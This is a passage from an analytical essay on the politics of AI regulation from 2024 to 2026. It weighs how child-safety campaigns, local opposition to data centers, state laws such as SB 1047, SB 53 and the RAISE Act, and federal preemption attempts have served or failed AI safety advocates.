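Chatbots fit this approach well because a company will find it hard to blame another user for words its own system wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. New York and California passed laws requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. California's law also requires companies to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and it lets injured people sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept minors from using many chatbots.

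Conservative groups have organized around the same concern. The Alliance for a Better Future started in March 2026 and planned to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI (Mitchell 2026, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*). Its policy council has members from nine organizations, at least three of which also endorsed the Sunset Section 230 Act: the American Principles Project, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Groups that had failed to win repeal could bring their members and their experience of fighting platforms to a new campaign with a better chance of success.

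In the alliance's polling, 77 percent of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. Few real candidates would say they want no restrictions, so the figure probably exaggerates how much the issue would affect a vote. Mitchell also reports that the White House tried at least twice to kill state bills on AI and child safety, in Utah and Florida. In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton opposed the 2025 attempt at federal preemption because it would have undone a child-protection law the state had just passed.

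Narrow bills have advanced more easily in Congress than broad ones, although most are still pending. The table draws on Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act | Let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves | Passed the Senate in January; the House had not taken it up |
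| Durbin and Hawley's liability bill | Let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen | Part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill |
| Durbin and Hawley's arbitration bill | Stop companies from forcing such cases out of court and into private arbitration | Introduced on November 16 |
| KIDS Act | Combine many rules on children's use of the internet | Passed the House in June; the Senate had a competing bill |

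The KIDS Act has the widest reach and revives the parties' old disagreement over content moderation. The House and Senate differ over a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Such a duty requires somebody to decide what harms a child. An official in one state might include posts that encourage teenagers to change gender, while an official in another might include posts that insult teenagers who do. Both parties want to protect children, but once the bill covers legal speech, they want platforms to remove different things.

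### Shared remedies and borrowed labels

Anger at the platforms lasted through four Congresses without producing a general reform, because a bill has to specify what companies must do. A campaign to "rein in Big Tech" can keep its members together for years by never specifying this. AI safety advocates who join one should ask early whether their allies would accept the same bill text, since people who dislike the same executives may still disagree about what the law should require.

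On that test, AI safety's main demands are closer to the Take It Down Act than to Section 230 reform. Neither party wants chatbots to help people make chemical weapons, and Lutnick kept the tests for that risk while complaining about censorship. A bill could require those tests without mentioning what a model may say about race or elections. But removing images costs a platform very little, while a strict testing rule could delay a product worth billions, and a pause would cost far more. The industry may still fight a remedy that both parties support.

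People can decide whether to listen to a bill's supporters based on a label, before reading the bill. The label "safety" put researchers who study loss of control in the same category as the moderators who had deleted people's posts. The industry's insults also group different critics together. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter in Arizona, told Mickle that "doomers is a new one" after years of being called other things. Being lumped together may help a coalition by giving its members a common grievance, but it also makes each member answer for the others' views.

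Campaigners have used child safety to reach audiences they could not reach with "AI safety". Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, became concerned after an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He hosted a discussion at church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that is also concerned about long-term risks. He then spoke about AI's dangers at other churches and helped write materials about AI for faith leaders. Mickle quotes Grayston asking for "common-sense regulation", a phrase that could include a testing law or only cover protections for families.

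But advocates who campaign under the name of child safety also take on its disputes. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argues on Techdirt that the KIDS Act would push websites to check everyone's age and threaten private messaging. His group supported San Francisco's ban on facial recognition and might be a useful ally against secretive AI companies. An AI safety group that backed the KIDS Act would end up arguing with the foundation about whether adults should have to show identification to use the internet.

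## Data centers: does local opposition reduce the risk from advanced AI?

People who object to the same data center usually agree on the remedy. A *data center* is a building full of computer servers. The largest hold thousands of servers and need enormous amounts of electricity and a steady supply of water for cooling. A neighbor who dreads the noise, a family with a rising power bill and a researcher who fears superintelligence can all ask the planning board to reject the project. Whether a rejection makes advanced AI less dangerous depends mostly on what the developer does next.

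### Who comes to the hearings

In September 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning commission hearing in Howell Township, Michigan, on a zoning exemption for a billion-dollar data center, reportedly for Meta, that its backers later abandoned. The commission usually drew an audience of about three and had to find a bigger room. Almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water, according to Understanding AI, and one said the complex would destroy the area's rural nature. Dan Bonello, who organized against the project, described a crowd that ranged from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers".

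Howell was an early case of local opposition to data centers, which is now common. Teirstein and Yoder report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that more than 800 groups in 49 states are fighting about 1,500 planned data centers, and that 70 percent of Americans told Gallup they oppose building one locally. The usual complaints are about electricity bills, water, noise, land, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies. A few people join because of existential fears about AI.

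Some observers think opposition to data centers is really about AI, even when nobody mentions it. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centers a proxy for what citizens think of AI, since they are its most visible part. If so, this would help AI safety advocates, because the opponents they recruit would already be worried about AI.

Factories that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition, Understanding AI points out. One of its readers suggested that this is because a factory employs a lot of people, while a finished data center employs very few. Residents may simply be weighing what their town would gain and lose. A paper mill in a Maine town of fewer than 5,000 people closed in 2023, eliminating hundreds of jobs. When officials scheduled a vote on putting a data center on the site, nobody spoke for or against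 it, and they approved it unanimously, MultiState reports. Worry about AI surely adds to the anger in some places, but it didn't lead anyone in this town to speak against the project.

### Cancellations, moratoria and referenda

Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks local fights over energy and data centers, found about 99 contested projects in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Developers or officials canceled 25 projects that year, up from six in 2024. They canceled at least 20 more, worth more than $41.7 billion, in the first three months of 2026 (Heatmap News, *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026*, 2026). By the end of September, the value of projects canceled that year had reached at least $260 billion, half of it in the third quarter (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). About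 half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were canceled.

McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that the research firm Relae found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's value. Local governments stopped 11 of them through denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost.

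Some widely quoted totals include delayed projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The same tracker counted 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A delayed project may still open a few months late, so these totals are a weaker measure of lost computing power than Heatmap's. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the industry, accepts that delays occur but rejects the popular claim that half of the American data centers due in 2026 are late.

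New York was the first state to bar new large data centers statewide. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul decided to act alone, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Her July 14 executive order bars new large data centers for up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the power grid, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Data Center Watch says Maine had come within one House vote of enacting a statewide ban first, but it had none when Hochul signed the order. By October, Heatmap News was also referring to a state-level moratorium in Texas. The governors elected in Georgia, Ohio and Texas in November have all promised moratoria, according to Mansoor (2026) in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*.

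Voters favored limits on data centers in 46 of 47 local referenda in 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a tally for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The figure is widely quoted as a result of the November elections, but it includes six contests held earlier in the year. On November 3, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 contests. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

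In the 40 results, voters approved 17 full or partial bans and 10 milder measures, including three six-month moratoria in Maine towns, and defeated 13 measures that favored data centers. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. The places that voted were also not typical of the country. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and a question about data centers is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Gallup's 70 percent, which is still high, is a better guide to national opinion.

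### Water, electricity and keeping quiet

Water is the reason press accounts most often give for opposition, according to Heatmap, but it is the weakest of the main complaints. *Understanding AI* concludes that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure.

A data center that uses a trivial share of the country's water could still take a lot from one small town's wells. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project partly because the Great Salt Lake is already drying up. To make a sound complaint about water, opponents need to identify the source a project would draw on and how much it would take. Grove City, Ohio, came close to this standard in November, when its residents gave themselves a vote on any development that uses more than 500,000 gallons a day, whether or not it is a data center.

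The complaint about electricity is better founded. Data centers use a great deal of power, and utilities sometimes spread the cost of new lines and equipment over all their customers. Studies cited in Fortune (2026) project that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover things like local wires. If wholesale power made up $60 of a $150 monthly bill (invented figures), the increase would add $3.60 to $17.40, or roughly 2 to 12 percent. Microsoft and other large operators have promised not to pass such costs on, but many voters don't believe them.

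An AI safety advocate at a hearing has no duty to correct every neighbor who exaggerates the water problem, and talking only about AI is not lying. Silence is harder to defend if the advocate organized the meeting, handed out a leaflet with the exaggerated figure or came as an expert on AI. If a board member asks such an advocate whether the figure is right, an evasive answer is deceptive.

Relying on the water argument is also poor strategy, because developers can address the complaint and still build. The largest project to fail in the first quarter of 2026 was Project Jarvis, a $13.5 billion data center near Port St. Lucie, Florida. Its developers had offered to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings far enough back that drivers wouldn't see them. They still lost a planning vote and withdrew, but another board might well have accepted those terms.

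The complaint about electricity is true, but a company can answer it by paying for its own power. Residents who simply don't want a data center nearby are harder to satisfy, so they may be the most dependable allies at a hearing for someone who wants AI development to slow down.

### A construction ban as leverage

Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are trying to use this anger to do more than block local projects. The bill they announced in March 2026 would ban data center construction nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

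The bill is meant to reverse who benefits from deadlock in Congress. At present, companies keep building when Congress does nothing about AI. Under the bill, they would have to stop, which would give the industry's lobbyists a strong reason to want a law. Data center opponents would get an immediate reprieve, and advocates for AI safety, children and workers would gain bargaining power. These advocates could therefore support the bill without believing that data centers themselves do any harm.

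Under this bargain, construction resumes once the law passes, so the neighbors who supplied most of the votes would lose their reprieve when the safety advocates got their rules. A legislator from a town with a pending project might prefer that Congress never pass the law. The industry would push for the weakest law that could count as comprehensive. A law that covered power bills and children but not the testing of advanced models would lift the ban without improving AI safety.

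A moratorium's effect on AI risk depends largely on the condition for lifting it. New York's moratorium stops data center construction until the state writes rules on the environment and the grid. The state could finish those rules and let construction restart without asking any developer to test a model.

The federal bill has little support in Congress. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that by September it had no Senate co-sponsors and 14 Democratic supporters in the House, although Steve Bannon had publicly backed it. One experienced forecaster had told Understanding AI that its chance of passing was "less than zero". The idea of a moratorium has gained support since then. Planetizen, the planning news site that carried McLaren's article, reported that some of the incoming Democratic leaders in the House urged a national one after the elections. A moratorium without the second half of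 the bill would please the data centers' neighbors just as much but give AI safety advocates no leverage.

A national ban would also divide organized labor. Construction unions tend to want data centers, since a single project can provide hundreds of building jobs. Other workers get few of those jobs and may fear the AI that data centers will run. National Nurses United, for example, was a partner in the October walkout demanding a freeze on AI. A federation that includes both electricians and nurses can easily agree that operators should hire union labor or pay for their own power. Endorsing a construction ban would be much harder, because the electricians would lose immediate work to protect the nurses from a possible future loss.

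### From a blocked site to a slower industry

A local refusal to host a data center reduces the risk from advanced AI only if the refusal holds and the developer doesn't build the same data center somewhere else. The lost capacity must also leave the companies that train the most advanced models short of computing power, and somebody must use the time gained to make those models safer.

Local opposition sometimes fails to stop a data center. In Saline, Michigan, construction began within weeks of a local vote against the project, according to Fortune. Opposition probably fails more often to keep a blocked project from moving elsewhere. After a developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north in Stokes County. A reader of Understanding AI doubted that one replaced the other, because the Matthews site was 120 acres and the Stokes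 County site is 1,800. If it was a replacement, Matthews avoided the data center, but the industry ended up with a site 15 times as large.

Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI announced a gigawatt data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025, though not because an American town had rejected it. CIO Dive (2026) reported that worldwide spending on data centers was on course to pass $1 trillion in 2026, so many other companies could build elsewhere. Moving a data center abroad does little for people who fear loss of control, since a dangerous system is about as dangerous in Abu Dhabi as in Michigan. It also makes inspection harder for those who want American officials to examine these systems.

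A rough calculation gives a sense of the delay so far. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the American projects due to start construction between January 2026 and December 2030 at about $3 trillion. Spread evenly over those 60 months, that is $50 billion a month. Heatmap's $260 billion of cancellations in 2026 therefore equals about five months of planned construction, if developers replace none of it. The more they rebuild elsewhere, the shorter the delay:

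| Share rebuilt elsewhere on the original schedule | Investment lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $260 billion | 5.2 months |
| Half | $130 billion | 2.6 months |
| Nine-tenths | $26 billion | About two weeks |

Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) estimates that New York's order halted around $10 billion of development, which equals about six days on the same scale.

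The table depends on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky:

- **Moving costs no time.** In practice a developer who starts again in another county loses months, so the lower rows are somewhat too short.
- **Heatmap's total is right.** Hidden project costs would make the delay longer. If Relae's smaller figure for the third quarter is nearer the truth, it would be shorter.
- **Cancellations stop in September 2026.** At the third quarter's pace they would run at $43 billion a month, close to the $50 billion of monthly starts. If developers replaced nothing, the delay would then grow by most of a month every month.
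- **Developers would have built the canceled projects.** This one is the most doubtful.

Developers often announce more than they build, and power demand gives a rough check on how much more. The projects canceled in the first quarter of 2026 would have used at least 3.5 gigawatts and cost roughly $12 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $3 trillion pipeline would need about 250 gigawatts. Yet the research group BloombergNEF expects all American data centers together to use 106 gigawatts in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Either that forecast is far too low or developers will never build much of what they have announced. The true delay is close to zero if the canceled projects were mostly speculative, but it could be more than twice as long as the table suggests if they were mostly serious.

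The largest companies' budgets show no sign of a slowdown yet. In May 2026 the rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital spending by six of them to $785 billion for the year and nearly $1 trillion for 2027, Fortune reported. That was before the record third quarter, but in October Heatmap News still expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. This spending does not guarantee working computers, since a company could have plenty of chips but too few buildings to house them.

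A shortage of data center sites would probably affect the leading AI developers last, because the richest companies can outbid everyone else for the sites that remain. A company that did run short of computing power could cut back its public services before its research. Data centers also store photographs, run payrolls and answer chatbot questions, so blocking one doesn't necessarily slow the training of an advanced model. Opponents in Seattle were fighting at least five large data centers, including a six-story building downtown. Stopping a building like that reduces the computing power on the market, but not necessarily the amount used for such training.

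The effect of local opposition also depends on when advanced AI arrives. Most cancellations come early in a project's life, and a data center that fails at the zoning stage in 2026 might not have opened until 2028 or later. Blocking it would do almost nothing to reduce the risk if AI overtakes its makers by mid-2028. It would help more if that happens in the 2030s, but developers would then have longer to find another site.

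On these figures, local opposition has so far delayed the American industry as a whole by between a few days and several months, and the companies building the most advanced AI by less. That isn't negligible to someone who thinks every month counts, but it is well short of a pause, and a zoning denial doesn't make anyone use the extra time for safety research.

### Beyond one town

The effect would be larger if people who beat one data center went on to fight for AI laws. Some opponents were organizing on the wider issue before they had a site to fight. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) recounts that 350 Seattle, the local Democratic Socialists of America and other groups held panel discussions on data centers and the AI industry in the fall of 2025. At the time, no company had publicly announced a large project in the city, and the organizers were thinking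 about how to help communities in Central Washington. When news of the five Seattle projects broke in April 2026, they were ready, and Seattle soon became the largest American city with a moratorium.

These were experienced activist groups with other causes to go back to, so their persistence is little evidence of whether Howell's grandmothers will stay involved. Understanding AI doubts that many residents will do so once their own site is safe. The rapid growth in the number of local groups shows that new towns are joining, but not whether earlier ones stay. A coach party from north Devon joined the London march of December 2026, which is a small sign that some people will travel for a wider campaign, but those marchers still had a data center to stop.

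Permanent bans need less sustained support than temporary ones, as the city bans on facial recognition showed. The Maine towns' six-month moratoria and New York's one-year order will lapse unless somebody renews them.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that opponents of data centers need to go beyond local campaigns. He traces the various local fears to one business strategy, in which a few companies borrow heavily to build computing power and can repay their debts only by selling AI on a vast scale, most likely to replace office workers. If they succeed, he argues, income will shift from workers to owners, and governments that tax capital lightly will have less money to help people who lose their jobs. If they fail, they will probably demand a public rescue like the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009. A town would be exposed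 to either outcome even if it turned down a data center.

With federal action blocked for now, Huq looks to states and localities for steps that could lead to national regulation. Jacobin summarizes one aim as making technology companies bear the social costs of their speculative investments. A statewide charge would be harder to escape than a zoning denial, because a developer couldn't avoid it by moving to the next county. It would also make construction more expensive, which would slow it somewhat.

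Huq wants this for economic reasons and doubts that AI will bring large productivity gains. A company could meet Huq's objection by paying in full for the power, the lost jobs and the risk to taxpayers, even if it understood little about controlling its models. Huq concedes that voters perceive the larger dilemma "only weakly" and sees an opening for the left to explain it to them. AI safety advocates who go to the same hearings will offer those voters a different explanation and propose a different law.

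New York's ban on fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, suggests that a win in one state may not spread to others. Alex Beauchamp, who campaigned for the ban and now works against data centers for Food & Water Watch, assumed other states would follow New York's 2014 decision. Instead, the issue became partisan, and only five states ban fracking today.

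## Laws and declarations, 2024 to 2026: what alliances won for AI safety

Local fights over cameras, couriers and data centers rarely lead to a vote on rules for advanced AI itself. Since 2024, several bills and one large declaration have addressed severe risk directly, so they are a fairer test of whether allies help AI safety. If Alex McCoy of Humans First is right, safety measures should do badly when specialists campaign alone and better once unions or parents join. But if Anton Leicht is right, the allies' own demands should survive while the safety provisions are dropped.

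### SB 1047 and its outside supporters

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year from 2026.

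The bill had three sponsors. Two worked on AI: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth group Encode. The third, Economic Security California Action, mostly campaigned on living costs and corporate power. When the bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to urge him to sign it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. On September 24, more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers published their own letter.

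The bill contained nothing about acting jobs or digital replicas. Hollywood also continued to support it after winning protections of its own. A week before the entertainers' letter, Newsom had visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two laws that protect performers from unauthorized AI copies.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. An AI ethics researcher could have made the second objection. But the bill's most powerful opponents were OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, along with prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Few of them asked for a law on sensitive data instead.

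SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature comfortably, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and California's legislators have not overridden a veto in more than 40 years. The actors brought the bill publicity, but there is no sign that they made their future support for Newsom conditional on his signature. Unions did set that condition for their nine AI bills in 2026, and he signed seven. McCoy's argument is about this kind of power, which SB 1047's allies never really used.

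The episode also does not fit Leicht's prediction, because no ally asked for a safety provision to be dropped to make room for one of its own. Legislators weakened the bill in August to answer the industry's complaints, removing a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

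### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of its advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes had written it to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The last column below describes the rewritten version.

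| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above the computing and cost thresholds | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
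| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047, but its definition of catastrophic risk still includes the danger that most worries AI safety advocates, a model escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report such dangers. But a developer largely writes its own safety plan, chooses how to test its models, and needs no outside approval to release them.

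Broad alliances seem to have mattered little to SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, a small policy group. The larger changes since 2024 were the experts' report, the removal of the most expensive duties and an endorsement from Anthropic. A provision for outside audits from 2030 was removed from the draft shortly before the final vote. Anthropic's position fits Bruce Yandle's account of businesses that gain from regulation. The company already published a safety policy, so the law would cost it little and require less careful rivals to do the same. This made Anthropic a useful ally, but it could not be expected to fight for audits.

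The RAISE Act, a bill on catastrophic risk, attracted allies from another cause. In December 2025, more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media, asked Hochul to sign it without changes. ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project, two groups that campaign against technology companies, organized their letter. Hochul rewrote the bill anyway. According to press reports, she had at first wanted to adopt California's text almost whole, but the final version kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and added an office to oversee the companies. The parents may have helped win those concessions, but so may the bill's sponsors, who negotiated them.

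Both laws fit the "rewritten" outcome in the hypothetical vote. Governors and companies rewrote them, and a narrow safety group would have faced the same problem. The best argument that a narrow group did well is that SB 53 passed. Moderate requests sometimes succeed, which some campaigners had doubted after SB 1047's veto, but SB 53 passed only after that more demanding bill had failed.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Likely presidential candidates were then hurrying to show they took AI seriously. Recent alarm about the technology probably influenced them more than any actor's endorsement had in 2024.

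### The ten-year ban on state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have been of little use if Congress had stopped states from enforcing them. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed Donald Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote. Few people had noticed that it included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. Woolf reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the package and then told reporters she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

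The opponents who came together over the next few weeks had quite different reasons:

- **Child protection.** State senator Angela Paxton, a former teacher and school counselor, was defending the new Texas law on children and AI. The Texas legislature had just finished a session that it holds every two years, so it would have had no early chance to respond.
- **States' rights.** Greene called the moratorium a violation of them. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported American dominance in AI but would not give up their power to protect citizens.
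- **Artists' rights.** Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to stop people from using AI to copy a performer's voice without permission. Musicians in Nashville did not want to lose it.
- **Distrust of the industry.** Bannon objected to giving "tech bros" a decade without regulation. Bernie Sanders, fellow senator Ed Markey and union leaders opposed the moratorium from the left.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas changed the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get federal broadband money. At the end of June, he and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five. Their compromise also exempted some laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

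The side deal tried to satisfy child-safety groups and the Nashville music industry, but offered nothing to people who wanted rules for the most advanced models. The condition about burdens also made the exemptions uncertain, because almost any law that restrains a company burdens it. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal about a day after making it. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

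The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The real contest was much closer. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats and their allies 47. Woolf names three Republican rebels, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If they had been the only ones, the amendment would have had 50 votes and failed on a tie. Blackburn's vote would have made it 51. Other Republicans may have quietly rebelled too, but on these numbers Blackburn, the senator most concerned with children and musicians, could decide the outcome.

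Existential risk had little to do with the opposition to the moratorium. The politicians Woolf quotes talked mainly about children and the powers of the states. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, came closer to AI safety concerns when he called it blasphemous to create something greater than the human mind, but he objected on religious grounds. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the industry, thought a language model could pose an existential risk only by putting so many people out of work that they started a bloody revolution. AI safety groups also lobbied against the moratorium, but an alliance with these members could hardly have agreed on a testing law.

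Still, AI safety advocates gained a great deal from the moratorium's defeat. Newsom signed SB 53 three months after the vote, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act less than three months later. Under the House version of the moratorium, neither state could have enforced its law until 2035. Under Cruz's version, California and New York might have refused the broadband money and kept their laws, but their governors would have had a good excuse for another veto. This is the clearest case in which allies' help protected AI safety measures. Matthew Barnett had warned that other people's rules would reduce AI risk only by coincidence. In 2025 the groups' interests did coincide, because a general ban on state laws threatened both Nashville's singers and AI safety researchers.

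### Preemption by other means

In November 2025, Republican leaders again sought support for language to block state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but could not get enough votes.

Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11 created a task force of government lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it also cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. The order directed officials to draft a national law but leave alone state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. These exceptions protected laws that mattered to two of the largest groups of AI's critics,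 but not laws on catastrophic risk.

A president can't cancel a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC pointed out, but an order can make a law harder to keep. In 2024 Colorado passed an act to protect people from discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. Polis had doubted the original act from the beginning and legislators had already delayed it, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override acts like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

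SB 53 and the RAISE Act both survived this campaign, but Colorado's AI ethics law did not. This doesn't match the fear that AI safety's allies will win while AI safety loses, although Colorado's law was broader and affected many more businesses, so it had more opponents.

Congress, meanwhile, began to consider federal safety rules for AI companies in exchange for states giving up their own. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. On paper, the audit requirement went further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of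 which requires an audit.

Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Because at least one safety group had its own objection, the draft did not really test whether the AI safety movement would stand by its allies. A movement that cared only about audits might have been tempted to accept the deal despite their objections.

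Senate negotiators made a more generous offer in September. They wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

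Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than their June draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. These exceptions could partly reassure children's advocates, but the three blocked areas are almost exactly what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover or what safety advocates hope to add to those laws.

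The bill exposes the weakness of Leicht's narrow alliances, because a parents' group or a union could keep most of its state laws under it and would then have less reason to oppose it. The bill would still need strong federal rules in those three areas to be a good trade for AI safety. But some allies evidently recognize this kind of offer and refuse it. EPIC has contested each of the administration's attempts at preemption, and Megan Garcia has ruled out a similar trade.

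On November 19, Trahan proposed a different version called *floor preemption*, under which federal law sets a minimum, as it does for wages, and states may go further. This would remove most of the conflict between state safety laws and a national one, but somebody would have to decide whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, for example, is stricter than California's usual 15 days, but California's 24-hour deadline is stricter when lives are in danger.

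No federal law had overridden state AI safety rules by early December 2026, despite 18 months of attempts. The alliance that formed over children, singers and states' rights had kept the question from being settled long enough for Congress to start discussing audits. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January, and Smith (2026) expected in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard without ending the differences between states.

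### A coalition built on purpose

The opponents of the moratorium had come together by accident. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, wanted a more lasting alliance, so it invited people to a hotel in New Orleans on January 26 to 28, 2026. The guest list was secret. About 90 people learned who else was there only when they entered the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies' repost of the opening of The Verge's account. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives, and progressives who had urged Sanders to run for president met supporters of Trump.

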